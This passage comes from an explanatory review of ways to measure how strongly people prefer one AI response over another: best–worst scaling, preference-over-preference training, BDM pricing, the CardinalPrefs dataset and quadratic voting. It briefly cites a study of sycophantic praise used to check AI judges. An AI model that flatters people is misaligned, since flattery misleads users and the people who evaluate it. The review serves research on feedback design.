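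The researchers then used news headlines that people had originally rated from 0 to 100. When GPT-3.5 judged all six emotions at once, as those people had, its ratings matched the human scores better than best–worst scaling did for five of the six. Bagdon and colleagues explain that most headlines had low human ratings, but best–worst scaling spread the scores out because one headline must always be chosen as highest and another as lowest. The method can therefore make small differences look large, which is a serious drawback for measuring strength of preference.

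Researchers still use best–worst scaling on language relevant to chatbots. For example, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) collected 718 judgments identifying the sentences with the most and least intense praise in sets of four. It used the resulting scores to check AI judges but didn't test those scores against human ratings.

### Asking which difference is larger

Best–worst scores come from how often people pick something, so like other choice frequencies they can confuse an obvious difference with an important one. A more direct question shows people two pairs. Suppose A is better than B, and C is better than D. If someone says the first improvement is larger, then

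$$u(A) - u(B) > u(C) - u(D)$$

where $u$ is the value they place on each response. The pairs can come from different prompts, so the answer provides the information that was missing in Whitfill and Slocum's proof about ordinary comparisons.

One such answer gives only an order, but several together can put limits on a ratio without anyone naming a number. Suppose someone ranks five essays and says that each of the four steps from worst to best matters more than correcting a typo. Going from the worst essay to the best is then worth more than correcting four typos. If correcting a drug dose matters more than that whole improvement, it is also worth more than four typos. An upper limit works the same way. If each of ten steps between some other essays matters less than a typo, and all ten together matter more than the dose, the dose is worth less than ten typos.

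The idea resembles an older method from decision analysis called MACBETH, which Bana e Costa and Vansnick presented in 1994. A person compares two options at a time and describes the difference in attractiveness with one of six verbal categories. A computer then searches for numbers that fit all the answers. Suppose the person prefers A to B and B to C, but calls the difference between A and B strong and the difference between A and C weak. No numbers can fit these answers, so the person has to reconsider. *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) surveys the mathematics and the method's use in real decisions.

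*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* cites MACBETH as the basis for comparing two preferences, but MACBETH is a weaker precedent than this suggests because it was a way to avoid such comparisons. Critics of earlier methods had objected to making people compare two pairs of options. MACBETH's question is closer to asking for a strength label, but it adds a consistency check and derives numbers from the whole set of answers instead of using a fixed code such as 1, 2 and 3. It also relies on discussing contradictions with the person, which would be hard to do for thousands of prompts.

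### Training on compared preferences

The paper's own training method, DPO-PoP, is a version of margin loss in which the weaker preference sets the margin for the stronger one:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta_{\text{stronger}} - \Delta_{\text{weaker}})$$

Suppose the model's score gap is 1.5 for the stronger preference and 1 for the weaker. The pull toward widening the stronger preference's gap is then 0.38, compared with 0.18 under the plain loss. Training limits the weaker gap to between 0 and 10. It also treats that gap as a fixed number, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

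The researchers tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. Random sampling pairs preferences at random. Only the stronger one in each pair is trained, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others gets nine times as much training as one stronger than 10%. Iterative sampling pairs every preference with two weaker ones, so all of them get equal training.

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI raters scored the responses. The researchers used the differences between those scores to work out which preferences were stronger. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its second column gives the correlation between the model's score gaps and the AI raters' score differences.

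| Method | Accuracy on new pairs | Correlation with AI raters' differences | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.5 | |
| Margin loss, using the score differences | 71.9% | 0.34 | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Scaled loss, using the score differences | 72.1% | 0.34 | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 78.9 | 62.4% |

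Iterative sampling beat the next best method by about 8 points in accuracy, but it did so by getting more weak preferences right and more strong ones wrong. That is a bad trade if the strong ones involve dangerous advice. Its score gaps also matched the sizes of the AI raters' differences less closely than plain DPO's did. Random sampling didn't improve accuracy, but its score gaps matched those sizes best. It also did well when the model wrote new responses, although its lead over margin loss in the last column is too small to be sure of.

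Another experiment makes it doubtful that the gain in accuracy came from information about strength. The researchers added mistakes to the comparisons, with more mistakes when two preferences were close in strength. At the highest setting, two score differences that were 3 points apart would get the right label only 55% of the time. Yet accuracy under iterative sampling rose from 80.6% at the lowest setting to 84.3%, and the win rate for random sampling rose from 56% to 59%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the method tolerates noise, but much of the benefit may come from some other feature of the training. The labels probably aren't useless, though, because flipping them regardless of strength lowered the win rate.

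The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini compare preferences directly, using random sampling on 5,000 of them. Accuracy was 63.0%, about the same as the 62.8% for plain DPO, but the win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margin loss with the original score differences. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback judged the wins, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of a sample of prompts.

All the labels in these experiments came from AI. The paper calls the question "cognitively natural" for people, but its results can't show whether people answer it consistently or find it as difficult as MACBETH's designers feared.

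Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose a question that may be easier. A person first says which of two pairs is easier to tell apart, then picks the winner of that pair only. The method was developed for control tasks, in which people compare recordings of behavior. Its weakness for text is that the difference that is easier to see may not be the more important one. A typo, for example, is often easier to spot than a wrong dose. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another approach. People sort items into levels such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then say how the distances between levels compare. Someone might say that going from dangerous to acceptable matters twice as much as going from acceptable to good. This takes few questions, but every item in a level gets the same value.

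### Choosing between packages

Economists also use comparisons to avoid asking for a value directly. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in several features, usually including a price. For example, one cleanup program might clean 10 kilometers of river for $20 a year and another 30 kilometers for $50. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature affects what people pick. If an extra kilometer raises a program's estimated score by 0.02 and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.01, a kilometer is worth $2 a year.

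These choices don't solve the problem of scope. Dugstad and colleagues used them in their Norwegian study and still found some low elasticities. Prices can also act as anchors. People usually answer several questions in a row, so an early price may affect later choices, as the first payment did in one of the noise experiments.

Packages without prices could be useful for AI feedback. Suppose one model gives responses A and D to two prompts, and another gives B and C. If the values of the responses simply add up, preferring the first model means

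$$u(A) + u(D) > u(B) + u(C)$$

This is the earlier inequality with its terms rearranged, so a developer could ask whether people would rather have a safe dose and a misspelled poem, or a dangerous dose and a perfect poem. That question is probably easier to understand than which of two differences is larger, and it is closer to the choice the developer has to make.

### Which biases remain

| Design | Shift and stretch | Anchoring on numbers | Scope insensitivity |
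|---|---|---|---|
| Best–worst choices | No scale to shift or stretch | No number in the question | Items appear side by side, but the scores can exaggerate small differences |
| Comparing two preferences | No scale to shift or stretch | No number in the question | Two differences appear side by side, which may help |
| Choosing between priced packages | No scale to shift or stretch | Prices can pull answers | Remains in some studies |

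In theory, comparing two preferences is the most promising way to deal with scope neglect. Unlike a strength label, it has people judge a preference about a typo alongside one about a drug dose, and judging things together helped people take size into account in Hsee's experiments. It is unknown whether people would also do so when one pair contains nine factual errors and another contains one.

Comparing responses won't help if people miss the errors, as crowd workers often seem to have done when they compared answers with planted errors. Comparing the strength of two preferences could make this worse, because people must read four responses and keep two differences in mind. In best–worst scaling, one oversight can spoil several comparisons. If someone misses a dangerous dose and picks that response as the best of four, it is wrongly counted as better than the other three.

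Comparisons don't remove the effects of order either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that people's choices between AI responses often changed when the order was reversed, and that their choices could be circular, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Different people judged the two orders, so some of these reversals are ordinary disagreement. Two pairs can appear in eight arrangements, depending on which pair comes first and the order within each pair, and a developer would need to randomize across all eight. A shocking error in one question could also make the differences in the next seem trivial.

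If most people underestimate how harmful a wrong dose is, they will give the same wrong answer in any format, even if they answer consistently. Comparisons also don't show how much more one person cares than another, so counting everyone's answers equally ignores any difference in how much they have at stake.

Much of the extra work is reading. DPO-PoP used two comparisons per preference. At that rate, for 1,000 preferences, people would first read 2,000 responses to pick the winners, then do up to 8,000 more readings to compare the preferences. Asking people which difference mattered more right after they judge two pairs would avoid most of the rereading. The work in iterative sampling is harder to reduce. For a preference stronger than only 10% of the others, finding two weaker ones would take about 20 questions on average.

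## Do prices, budgets and limited votes measure strength better?

Comparing preferences avoids numbers but takes many questions. A price measures the size of a preference with one question, provided people answer truthfully. But people can write down a large sum in a survey without having to pay it, and they can tick "much better" for every pair without giving anything up. Economists have tried to fix this with real payments and with budgets that people must divide among several things.

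### Paying only in theory

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that asked for both amounts in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, so people typically overstated by about a third. The mean ratio was 2.60 because a few studies found very large differences, up to 25-fold. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate by a factor of two.

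Murphy and colleagues found that the factor by which people overstate grows with the stated amount, which can distort trade-offs in a way that a constant factor wouldn't. Their simplest model predicts that a stated $7.18 corresponds to an actual $3.89, and a stated $26.55 to an actual $10.24. The larger value is therefore 3.7 times the smaller one in the survey, but 2.6 times in predicted real payments. Part of this is probably statistical, since an unusually high stated value is more likely to be an overstatement. The comparisons also cover different goods and people, so they don't show how one person's answers would be distorted.

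Researchers disagree about which formats reduce bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options, a group that includes yes/no questions and payment cards. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analyzed 131 studies and also found that choice experiments reduced bias. But Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that indirect methods overstated real values more than direct questions did. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the three analyses group the formats differently and the last covers only consumer goods.

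Penn and Hu found that several simple remedies reduce the bias. Researchers can warn respondents that people tend to overstate, tell them that the survey may affect a real decision, or ask them afterward how certain they are. Auctions, which many economists expected to work better, reduced the bias only a little.

### A price that rewards honesty

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure, from 1964, is designed to make the truthful answer the most profitable one. A person names the most they would pay for something, and a random draw sets the price. If the price is no higher than their bid, they buy at that price. Otherwise they keep their money.

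Suppose someone values a better answer at $6 and the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $15.

| Bid | What happens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | Misses good deals at prices from $3 to $6 | $0.90 |
| $6 | Buys only when the price is no more than the value | $1.20 |
| $9 | Also buys at a loss at prices from $6 to $9 | $0.90 |

The bid decides whether the person buys but not what they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding low. For a true value $v$ and a bid $b$, the average gain is $(vb - b^2/2)/15$, which is highest when $b = v$.

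Small bidding mistakes cost almost nothing. A bid that is wrong by $1 loses about 3 cents on average, and one that is wrong by 10 cents loses about a thirtieth of a cent. Most improvements to a chatbot's answer are worth little to readers, so they would have little reason to price them carefully under this procedure.

People also misunderstand the rules. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) used a version in which people sell something instead of buying it. Each of 150 participants received a virtual object worth either 60 or 30 units of experimental money if they kept it. They named a minimum selling price, and the computer drew an offer between 0 and 100. The best price was the object's value (or one unit more), but only 13% of those with the 60-unit object and 5% of those with the 30-unit one named it. People who spent longer reading the instructions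 were more likely to get it right. An average mistake cost them about 1 to 3 euro cents, so they may not have tried very hard.

The average price was 73 units for the more valuable object and 54 for the other. Späth concludes that the method is suitable for comparing goods, even though the individual prices are wrong. That is reasonable if researchers only want to know which good people value more. The method is worse at measuring strength of preference. The objects' true values differed by 30 units but their prices differed by only 19, and an object worth twice as much got a price only 35% higher.

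Other experiments give mixed results. Späth reports that two earlier laboratory studies found optimal prices in 16.7% and 7.9% of cases, while a field experiment in Uganda found rational bids in about 86%. People also misunderstand mechanisms other than BDM. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes an experiment in which medical students used a matching system they had recently been through, this time with money at stake. Honest rankings are always best in that system, but 23% of the students submitted dishonest ones.

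People also may not know what an improvement is worth to them until they investigate. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) proves that BDM can give a poor estimate of people's average value when learning that value takes effort. For example, a rater who hasn't checked a drug dose can honestly bid very little for the answer with the correct dose.

Karim (2026) tried BDM on AI-generated text in *Artificial Aesthetics*. In this study, 117 people rated answers from four unnamed AI models, picked a model and bid up to $15 for access to it. The average bid was $6.70. Neither ratings of style nor ratings of clarity, tone and conciseness predicted the bids. Each extra point for style on a seven-point scale was associated with a $0.52 higher bid, with a 95% interval from about −$0.76 to $1.79.

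Karim suggests that users treat good writing as a baseline and won't pay extra for it. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because each person made only one bid. The comparison is therefore between different people's prices, and differences in income or in attitudes to paying for software could hide any effect of quality. The procedure also lost its main advantage because the purchases never took place.

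### A dataset of 25,000 prices

The largest attempt to use prices for AI feedback is CardinalPrefs, the dataset that Whitfill and Slocum released with their proof about ordinal data. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, they picked the better response and entered the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. They reported that adding a price made each item take roughly 6% to 10% longer, a small increase compared with asking people to compare two pairs.

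The published examples look sensible but don't test much. A pair valued at 6.34 contrasts a full answer about data structures with a response that is only a spreadsheet error message. A pair valued at 0.13 contrasts two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". Any strength label would probably separate these two pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum also compared their training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), with ordinary DPO. CDPO uses the squared-error loss on stated differences, with the price as the target. On new pairs, CDPO's score gaps predicted people's prices with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO's. They argue that if the prices were only noise, the two methods would do about equally well. But even if labelers always picked the right winner and chose the amount at random, CDPO would probably have the lower error, because it would still learn the average amount, and ordinary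 DPO has no information about that. Shuffling the amounts among the pairs before training would be a better check.

Their first experiment is more convincing because it tests trade-offs between prompts directly. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers priced the improvement on each prompt and also said which model was better overall. With so few prompts, ordinary DPO favors the model that wins on more of them, while CDPO favors the one whose improvements add up to more money.

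CDPO chose the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The labeler preferred CDPO's choice in 32 of these and DPO's in 4, and had no preference in the other 12, which count as right for both methods.

These results suggest that the amounts contain information about what matters across prompts. But if the same person gave the prices and the overall verdict, they could have added up their prices and chosen a verdict to match. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which could make the advantage look larger than it is.

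The second experiment used simulated labels, with a reward model supplying the "true" value of every response. CDPO was trained on the exact differences in value, and DPO only on which response won. CDPO improved average reward by 50% more than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Accurate strength labels could therefore be worth collecting even if they cost several times as much as labels that record only the winner. It's unclear from the simulation how much of this benefit would remain with human answers, because the simulated labels had no scope insensitivity, anchoring or differences in scale use.

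The third experiment used both methods to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the real prices. The table shows how often the trained models favored the response that people preferred, first counting every pair equally and then giving higher-priced pairs more weight. The constant $\beta$ comes from the DPO formula, and the main results use 0.1.

| $\beta$ | DPO, equal weight | CDPO, equal weight | DPO, weighted by price | CDPO, weighted by price |
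|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO did better on expensive pairs at every setting, as intended. At the main setting, though, both methods barely beat the 50% that guessing would give, and at the highest setting they did much worse. A lead of a few points is hard to trust when results vary this much with a single constant.

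Whitfill and Slocum had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the importance of each difference, as a check that didn't depend on the labelers' prices. Weighted by these ratings, CDPO scored 49.0% and DPO 46.0%. CDPO did better on differences of substance (47.2% to 44.8%), and DPO did better on style (66.7% to 55.6%).

On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons against GPT-4's answers and DPO won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe this as almost 55% more wins, but that makes a difference of 2.1 percentage points sound larger. They give no margin of error. CDPO and DPO scored nearly the same on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

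### Does money put everyone on the same scale?

Whitfill and Slocum argue that money offers "a natural calibration across labelers" because people already know what a dollar is worth. But they divided each labeler's prices by the standard deviation of that labeler's prices, which would be unnecessary if a dollar meant the same thing to all five labelers.

They justify the rescaling by proving that multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change which model is best. But the rescaling uses a different constant for each labeler, so, like standardizing Likert ratings, it works only if the labelers judge similar material and care about it equally.

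Differences in wealth are still a good reason to rescale. Someone with little money may offer $2 for an improvement that a richer person prices at $10, even if both care about it equally. Dividing each person's answers by their spread can correct for this, but it produces a relative score rather than a price. Some answers in the final dataset gave an improvement's value in dollars, and others gave it relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1. Fixing a reference is a good idea, much like the standard oil spill in environmental valuation, but mixing the two kinds of answers makes the numbers harder to interpret.

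Whitfill and Slocum defend their use of hypothetical payments by citing the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and stated values are not very different. That fits the meta-analysis's median ratio of stated to real values, which was 1.35, but not its finding that larger amounts tend to be more inflated.

Asking labelers to bid real money for better answers would also create a problem. Most prompts came from strangers, and a labeler gains nothing from a better answer to someone else's medical question. A labeler who bid honestly for their own benefit would bid zero, however dangerous the error. Researchers could instead sell people better answers to their own questions, but those prices would leave out harm to anyone else.

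Labelers earned about $15 an hour, plus a bonus for agreeing with one another. Agreement on a small separate set was about 67%. Paying for agreement can encourage careful work, but it can also lead people to state the amount they expect others to state. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) finds little evidence on whether more sophisticated rewards work when nobody knows the true answer. It adds that people respond to how they think a reward works, which may be wrong.

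Whitfill and Slocum report no test of scope (whether labelers would pay more to fix nine errors than one) or anchoring (whether a high price for one pair raised the price of the next). Letting labelers name any dollar amount avoids the ceiling of three-step labels. Because no price is proposed, labelers have no opening number to anchor on, but their own earlier prices remain a likely anchor.

### Votes that get more expensive

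Another approach is to give everyone the same number of artificial credits. In quadratic voting, people spend them on votes for or against several proposals, and $n$ votes on one proposal cost $n^2$ credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Someone with 100 credits could spend them all on eight votes on one proposal and six on another (64 + 36), or on ten votes on a single proposal.

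The rising price is meant to make votes proportional to strength of preference. The first vote on a proposal costs 1 credit, the second 3 more, the third 5 more and the tenth 19 more. If every vote on a proposal is worth $v$ to a person, they should keep buying until the next vote on each proposal gives the same value per credit. Ignoring rounding, the number of votes for proposal $k$ is then

$$n_k = \frac{10\,v_k}{\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \cdots}}$$

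for a budget of 100 credits. A proposal that matters twice as much gets twice as many votes.

In a constant-sum allocation, people divide a fixed budget of points among proposals, and each extra point on a proposal uses the same amount of the budget. If each extra point also adds the same value, the best strategy is to put everything on the proposal that matters most, even if the next is almost as important. People don't always do this, but *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which such budgets limited respondents to one or two issues.

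People may still like dividing points. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), respondents tried both ranking public projects and dividing points among them. On how well each method let them express their preferences, they rated points 7.63 out of 10 and ranking 6.06. Three quarters preferred points. These results can help in choosing a survey format, but people can feel they have expressed themselves well with numbers that don't match how much they care.

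The argument for quadratic voting assumes that votes have consequences. The method began as a way for a group to make a real decision with money. In an ordinary survey, nothing happens if someone spends credits carelessly, so any benefit has to come from making people think more carefully about their answers.

### Quadratic votes and Likert scales

Quarfoot and colleagues tested this with about 3,200 registered American voters and ten policy proposals, such as raising the minimum wage. Respondents used a seven-point Likert scale, 100 quadratic voting credits, or both, one after the other. The credits were artificial partly because real money would have introduced differences in wealth.

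Voters with credits went back and changed their answers on 35% of the proposals, compared with 8% for voters using the Likert scale. They took 132 seconds instead of 102, not counting a 90-second introduction. Completion rates were similar, although people liked the Likert survey slightly more. The budget also made people distinguish among issues they had rated as extremely important. Among those who used both methods, 13.1% gave the strongest Likert answer on at least eight proposals, but only 7.2% bought three or more votes on at least eight.

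At the end, respondents could ask for information about how to act on each issue. People who chose the strongest Likert support asked for it 42.3% of the time, and people who bought three or more supporting votes did so 42.8% of the time. Within the second group, requests became more common as the number of votes rose, whereas the Likert scale had put all these people in the same category. Voting may have distinguished them because of the budget or because it offered more steps.

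Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, used better evidence of how much people cared. They randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to a Likert scale, the same scale with a follow-up question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to donate to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, some wrote to senators about abortion and the minimum wage. (The researchers never made the donations because of a funding rule, but respondents didn't know this when they chose.)

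Quadratic votes had the strongest relationship with the donations. For the four outcomes measured later, moving from the lowest to the highest quadratic vote was associated with at least twice as large a change in behavior as the same move on the Likert scale. Adding the importance question increased the Likert scale's coefficient by at most 50%, which wasn't statistically significant. In the smaller later sample, the difference between quadratic voting and the importance question wasn't significant either.

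These comparisons probably overstate the advantage of quadratic voting somewhat. Few people can give an extreme answer within the budget, so the distance from the lowest answer to the highest covers more of the population than it does on a Likert scale where many people choose the ends. A correlation would be a fairer measure. Cavaillé and colleagues say that noise grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. They also lost 10% of the quadratic voting data, compared with 4% for the other methods, partly because more people dropped out. They suggest that the importance question may be enough for less politically charged issues. A similar question would be easy to add to AI feedback, though raters might call every medical error "extremely important".

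### The other items in the budget

Raters who draw on one budget for all their judgments have to make trade-offs that separate strength labels don't require. A rater who gives most of their credits to a spelling correction has fewer left for a safer drug dose. The budget also prevents anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers. If two people each spend all 100 credits, the squares of each person's votes add up to 100, so neither can increase all their votes at once.

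But this is much the same as dividing each person's answers by their spread, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a clearer explanation is worth 3 on some scale, a small factual correction 4 and a safer dose 40. A rater sees the explanation with one of the other two and votes according to the formula, with fractional votes allowed.

| Improvements sharing the budget | Votes for the explanation | Votes for the other improvement |
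|---|---|---|
| Explanation (3) and factual correction (4) | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Explanation (3) and safer dose (40) | 0.7 | 10.0 |

The explanation loses most of its votes although its value hasn't changed. The dose is worth ten times as much as the factual correction but gets only 25% more votes. If a developer pooled the two sets and used these votes as strength labels, the reward model would learn badly distorted trade-offs. Spending all the credits on each set also makes a set of trivial improvements look as important as a set of vital ones. Letting people save credits for later sets would help if they could guess what those sets would contain.

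Including the same reference improvement in every set would help more, because a developer could then divide all votes by the votes for the reference. If the reference is worth 2, the explanation gets 1.5 times as many votes as the reference in both sets, while the factual correction gets twice as many and the dose 20 times as many. This requires fractional votes, because with whole votes the best choice in the second set is to spend all 100 credits on the dose, leaving none for the reference.

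Cavaillé and colleagues haven't tested how the choice of issues affects the results. They also warn that a tight budget may lead people to cut votes at random, while a loose one may not force trade-offs. Quarfoot and colleagues found fewer zero votes than expected, possibly because people used leftover credits on issues they didn't care about. In AI feedback, the same habit could record a tie as a slight preference.

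Researchers can also vary the prices to see how people respond. In *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), people first answered two policy questions freely from 0 to 10, then answered them 19 more times under budgets in which a point on one question used more or less of the budget than a point on the other. The changes in their answers show what people will give up on one question to gain on the other. Twenty rounds for two questions would be far too slow for most AI feedback, but the method might work for calibrating a few important trade-offs.

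Two AI projects have used quadratic budgets for other purposes, but neither tested whether the votes reflect how much better one response is than another. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), people spent tokens on possible changes to an AI model that analyzed political videos, such as providing more specific facts. Average satisfaction was about 4 out of 5 under all four voting arrangements. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) has AI evaluators distribute up to 100 points among proposed answers and takes the square root of each allocation.

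For human raters, the main burden would again be reading. A policy proposal fits in one line, but ten pairs of chatbot responses could run to many pages. If raters revised a third of their answers, as the voters did, they would have to reread several pairs or rely on memory.
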